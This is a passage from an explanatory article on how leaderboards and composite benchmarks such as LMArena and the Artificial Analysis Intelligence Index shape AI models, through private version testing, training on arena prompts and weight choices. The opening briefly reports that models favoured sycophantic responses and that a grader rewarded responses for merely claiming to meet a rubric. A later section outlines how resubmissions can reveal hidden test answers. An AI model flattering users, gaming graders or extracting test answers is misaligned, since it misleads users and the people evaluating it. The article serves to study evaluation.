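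The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy had a positive weight in the fitted score. The models were given the principles and still preferred some responses that broke one of them. Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could replace it with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected score were much less swayed by users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

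They also varied the weight on fulfilling the user's request. Raising it made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful. The constitution discusses helpfulness and avoiding harm at length, and about 60% of the 329 criteria concern one or the other, but it leaves a lot of room in how to balance them. Two companies could adopt the same constitution, choose different weights and end up with noticeably different models.

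The fitted weights describe how three open models interpret the constitution, and Anthropic may train Claude with quite different weights. Publishing Anthropic's real weights would settle that question, but to work out a criterion's influence, readers would also need to know how much it varies between responses. They would need to know how often the grader is wrong, too. Someone who read only the science rubric, for example, wouldn't know that the judge was giving marks to responses for claiming to have met it.

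## What do composite benchmarks and leaderboards do to the models built for them?

Public rankings also shape models, but through developers' choices. A high ranking brings press coverage and customers, so a developer has a reason to train on data that resembles the test, reward whatever the test rewards, and release the model version that ranks highest.

### Choosing the best of many versions

In 2025 the most influential ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each vote is a kind of combined score, because a voter may weigh accuracy, tone and length in any proportion. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

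$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model rated 100 points above another on the site's scale should win 64% of votes between them, and one rated 11 points above should win about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because they identified each model's developer by asking the model who had made it. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

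Choosing the highest of several ratings favours those that are high by luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so the standard error was about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two identical copies would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. With the same standard error, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

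The gain from this luck shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and falling towards zero after that. LMArena also objected that Singh's simulation of larger gains used an arbitrary spread between versions. The simulation is weak evidence in any case, because Singh's paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another.

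Real differences between versions persist. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. This is true only if people vote for the answers that serve them best, and the GPT-4o update had just shown that users can like a model that flatters them.

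Meta's Llama 4 became the best-known case. In April 2025 its Maverick model rose to second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled users who had found it no better than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the leaderboard version may have been one "optimized for conversationality" that users couldn't get. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena confirmed that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its policies.

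### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt visitors send to it. Developers whose models were hosted by another company could request only 20% of the data. Popular models also appeared more often. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%.

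LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer may submit private versions if the site has room. It also said that open models receive 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), and together these receive 38.6%.

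Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

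| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. This suggests a narrow gain, although such a test could miss a real improvement in open-ended conversation. LMArena objected that people don't vote on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how far a model's rating on the site would rise. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with the site's rankings. But a correlation across models trained in ordinary ways may not hold for a model trained on the site's own prompts.

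### Arena's rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena's operators to publish every private result and limit the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions "subject to our system's constraints". Developers receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models.

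Arena has tightened other rules since early 2025. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena introduced this label in September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

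Arena has had to correct some of its own criteria too. It now also ranks models on how they behave as agents, partly by measuring steerability. This measure originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so making more mistakes gave a model more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. On 30 September, Arena began counting every turn that could be judged (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Twelve days later, it fixed a similar fault in its measure of how models recover from command-line errors, and many models changed rank.

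### An index made of nine tests

Other rankings average several benchmarks. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests, one of which supplies two scores. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights.

| Test | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% |
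| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
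| AA-Omniscience, hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

Some of these tests use gating. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its rules, however much of the work it finishes, and FrontierCode gives none if a program fails an essential check. The index itself is a weighted sum, so a model can make up for false answers with better code. Artificial Analysis tests languages other than English outside the index, so a developer who trained only to raise the index would have no reason to improve a model's Hindi.

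Even the published weights leave some of the formula's effect out of sight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale like Arena's, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

An extra 200 Elo points adds 0.1 to the score and 1.5 points to the 100-point index. If Artificial Analysis changed the divisor from 2000 to 1000, the same gain would add 3 points, although the stated weight would still be 15%. The company reserves the right to adjust this conversion as models improve.

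### Would other weights change the order?

Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points on the index, and someone moves a share $\delta$ of the total weight from test X to test Y. If A's leads on the two tests are $d_X$ and $d_Y$, then B overtakes A when

$$d_X - d_Y > \frac{g}{\delta}$$

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2 as of 7 June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max scored between 56.6 and 57.3. By 10 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis placed nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. The table shows how much a model's leads on two tests would have to differ for a change in weights to reverse each ranking.

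| Order | Lead on the index | Moving 5% of the weight | Moving 10% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.1 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Opus 4.7 over Qwen3.7 Max | 0.7 | 14 points | 7 points |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 24 points | 12 points |
| Fable 5 over other companies' best | Nearly 5 | Nearly 100 points | Nearly 50 points |

Fable 5 would therefore have stayed first under any modest change, while the order from third to sixth place depended on small choices. The order of the top two in early June, Opus 4.8 and then GPT-5.5, fell between these two cases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported later that month that Opus 4.8 had an Elo rating of 1638 and GPT-5.5 had 1531 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. That lead is worth about 5 points if GDPval-AA used the same conversion as AA-Briefcase. Moving 10% of the weight from GDPval-AA to a test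 on which GPT-5.5 led by 7 points would have put GPT-5.5 ahead.

Shifts of this size are well within the range that Artificial Analysis considers reasonable. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the June version, at 20%, and is no longer in the index. In Artificial Analysis' separate index for finance and accounting, described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its weight in the main index.

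A change in scoring can reorder models even within one test. Artificial Analysis reports AutomationBench-AA results in two ways. The index uses the average share of objectives completed, on which GPT-6 Astra leads with 68.5%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 66.7% and GLM-5.3 with 62.2%. GPT-6 Astra also leads on the share of tasks completed in full, with 41.6%, but Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 is third with 28.3%. A company that needs finished work would have a different second choice from one that can use partial work.

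### Arrow's theorem and the cost of variety

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It covers benchmarks that combine only each test's ranking of the models and ignore the size of the gaps. With at least three tests and three models, no such benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

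- It gives a result for every possible set of rankings.
- If every test ranks A above B, so does the benchmark.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two.

HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranks models by how often they beat the others across its tests, which breaks the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tests rank three models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. If a model gets one win for each model it beats on each test, A and B tie with 10 wins and C has 7. Now add a model D, so that the rankings become A, B, D, C on four tests, B, D, C, A on three, and C, A, B, D on two. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, although A and B are in the same order as before on every test. This scoring method is the Borda count again, the voting rule implicit in reward models. A developer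 could in principle help its main model by entering a second one that often beats a rival.

The theorem doesn't apply to an average such as the Intelligence Index, because an average uses the size of the scores, but its ranking depends on how each test is scaled. To measure this, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if random answers replaced some of a test's correct ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their expected order, so it has a similar effect to lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of reductions that changed the overall ranking most.

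The more the tests disagreed, the more the ranking could change. On a scale from 0 (all the tests rank the models identically) to 1 (their rankings are unrelated), the language benchmark SuperGLUE scored 0.13 and the Open LLM Leaderboard scored 0.82. The most disruptive cuts reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Those cuts could remove nearly all of a test's influence, but even when each test kept at least half of its correct answers, one of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move about 45 places.

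These are worst cases, and few people would choose weights to cause the most disruption. Zhang and Hardt observed this trade-off in the 18 benchmarks they studied, but Arrow's theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem requires a method that works for every possible set of rankings, and real tests may never produce the rankings that cause the conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when a benchmark with several criteria can avoid the impossibility.

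A stable ranking isn't necessarily a better one. A benchmark made of one test copied many times would be perfectly stable but no more informative than the single test. When varied tests rank models differently, they show that different models are good at different things, and someone choosing a model can learn more from its separate scores than from its overall rank.

### What hidden tests protect

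Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its index but keeps some of the questions private. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 unpublished tasks, and AA-Briefcase has a private test set with a small public sample. Hidden questions keep developers from training on the answers, but developers can still see from the weights which abilities will raise the index most.

Repeated submissions can reveal even a hidden test. Suppose a site reports the exact number of correct answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. A developer can submit one set of answers, then resubmit it with a single answer changed each time. Each change raises or lowers the score by one, which reveals the correct answer to that question, so 100 changes reveal the whole test. The hidden weights in a combined score are even easier to recover. A developer that can measure its own models on each of ten criteria can calculate all ten weights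 from the exact combined scores of ten sufficiently different models. Rounded scores, noisy scores and submission limits slow both methods. Private questions can also leak during testing, because a developer that runs its own model receives every question sent to that model.

A few evaluations hide scoring weights from the model being tested. In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had models read original Chinese mystery stories, pick out the sentences that were clues and name the people involved in the crime. They told the models that correct choices earned points and that naming an innocent person lost points. For the second story, they didn't tell the models that clues were worth between 1 and 4 points, or that a wrong name lost between 2 and 8 points depending on the character.

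Zou and Xu wanted to measure how well the models read the story, and feared that a model with the full list of points would instead choose answers to maximise its expected score. It might name fewer people to avoid large penalties, or concentrate on the clues worth the most points. The scoring rules support this concern. A correct name in the second story earned 2 points, so naming the most heavily penalised suspect was worthwhile only if the model was at least 80% sure of that suspect's guilt, compared with 50% for a suspect with a 2-point penalty.

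But a model that doesn't know the penalties has to guess how cautious to be, and a wrong guess can lower its score even if it has understood the story well. In 31 of the 37 valid runs on the second story, the models named the same three innocent people, losing 16 points. All eight models had negative average scores for naming suspects, so a model that named nobody would have scored higher than all of them on that part. Some of these losses may reflect too little caution as well as poor reasoning. Zou and Xu didn't run the test with the points disclosed, so their pilot can't show whether hiding them made the scores a better measure of reasoning.

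The weights also affect which model comes first. On the first story, GLM-5.2 had the highest average total, 15.0 points against 14.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model could earn up to 36 points for clues and 17 for names. If the two parts counted equally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would come first, with 33% of the available credit against 30%. Neither order is reliable, because each model had only five runs and the scores varied widely between them. Zou and Xu don't treat the results as a ranking.
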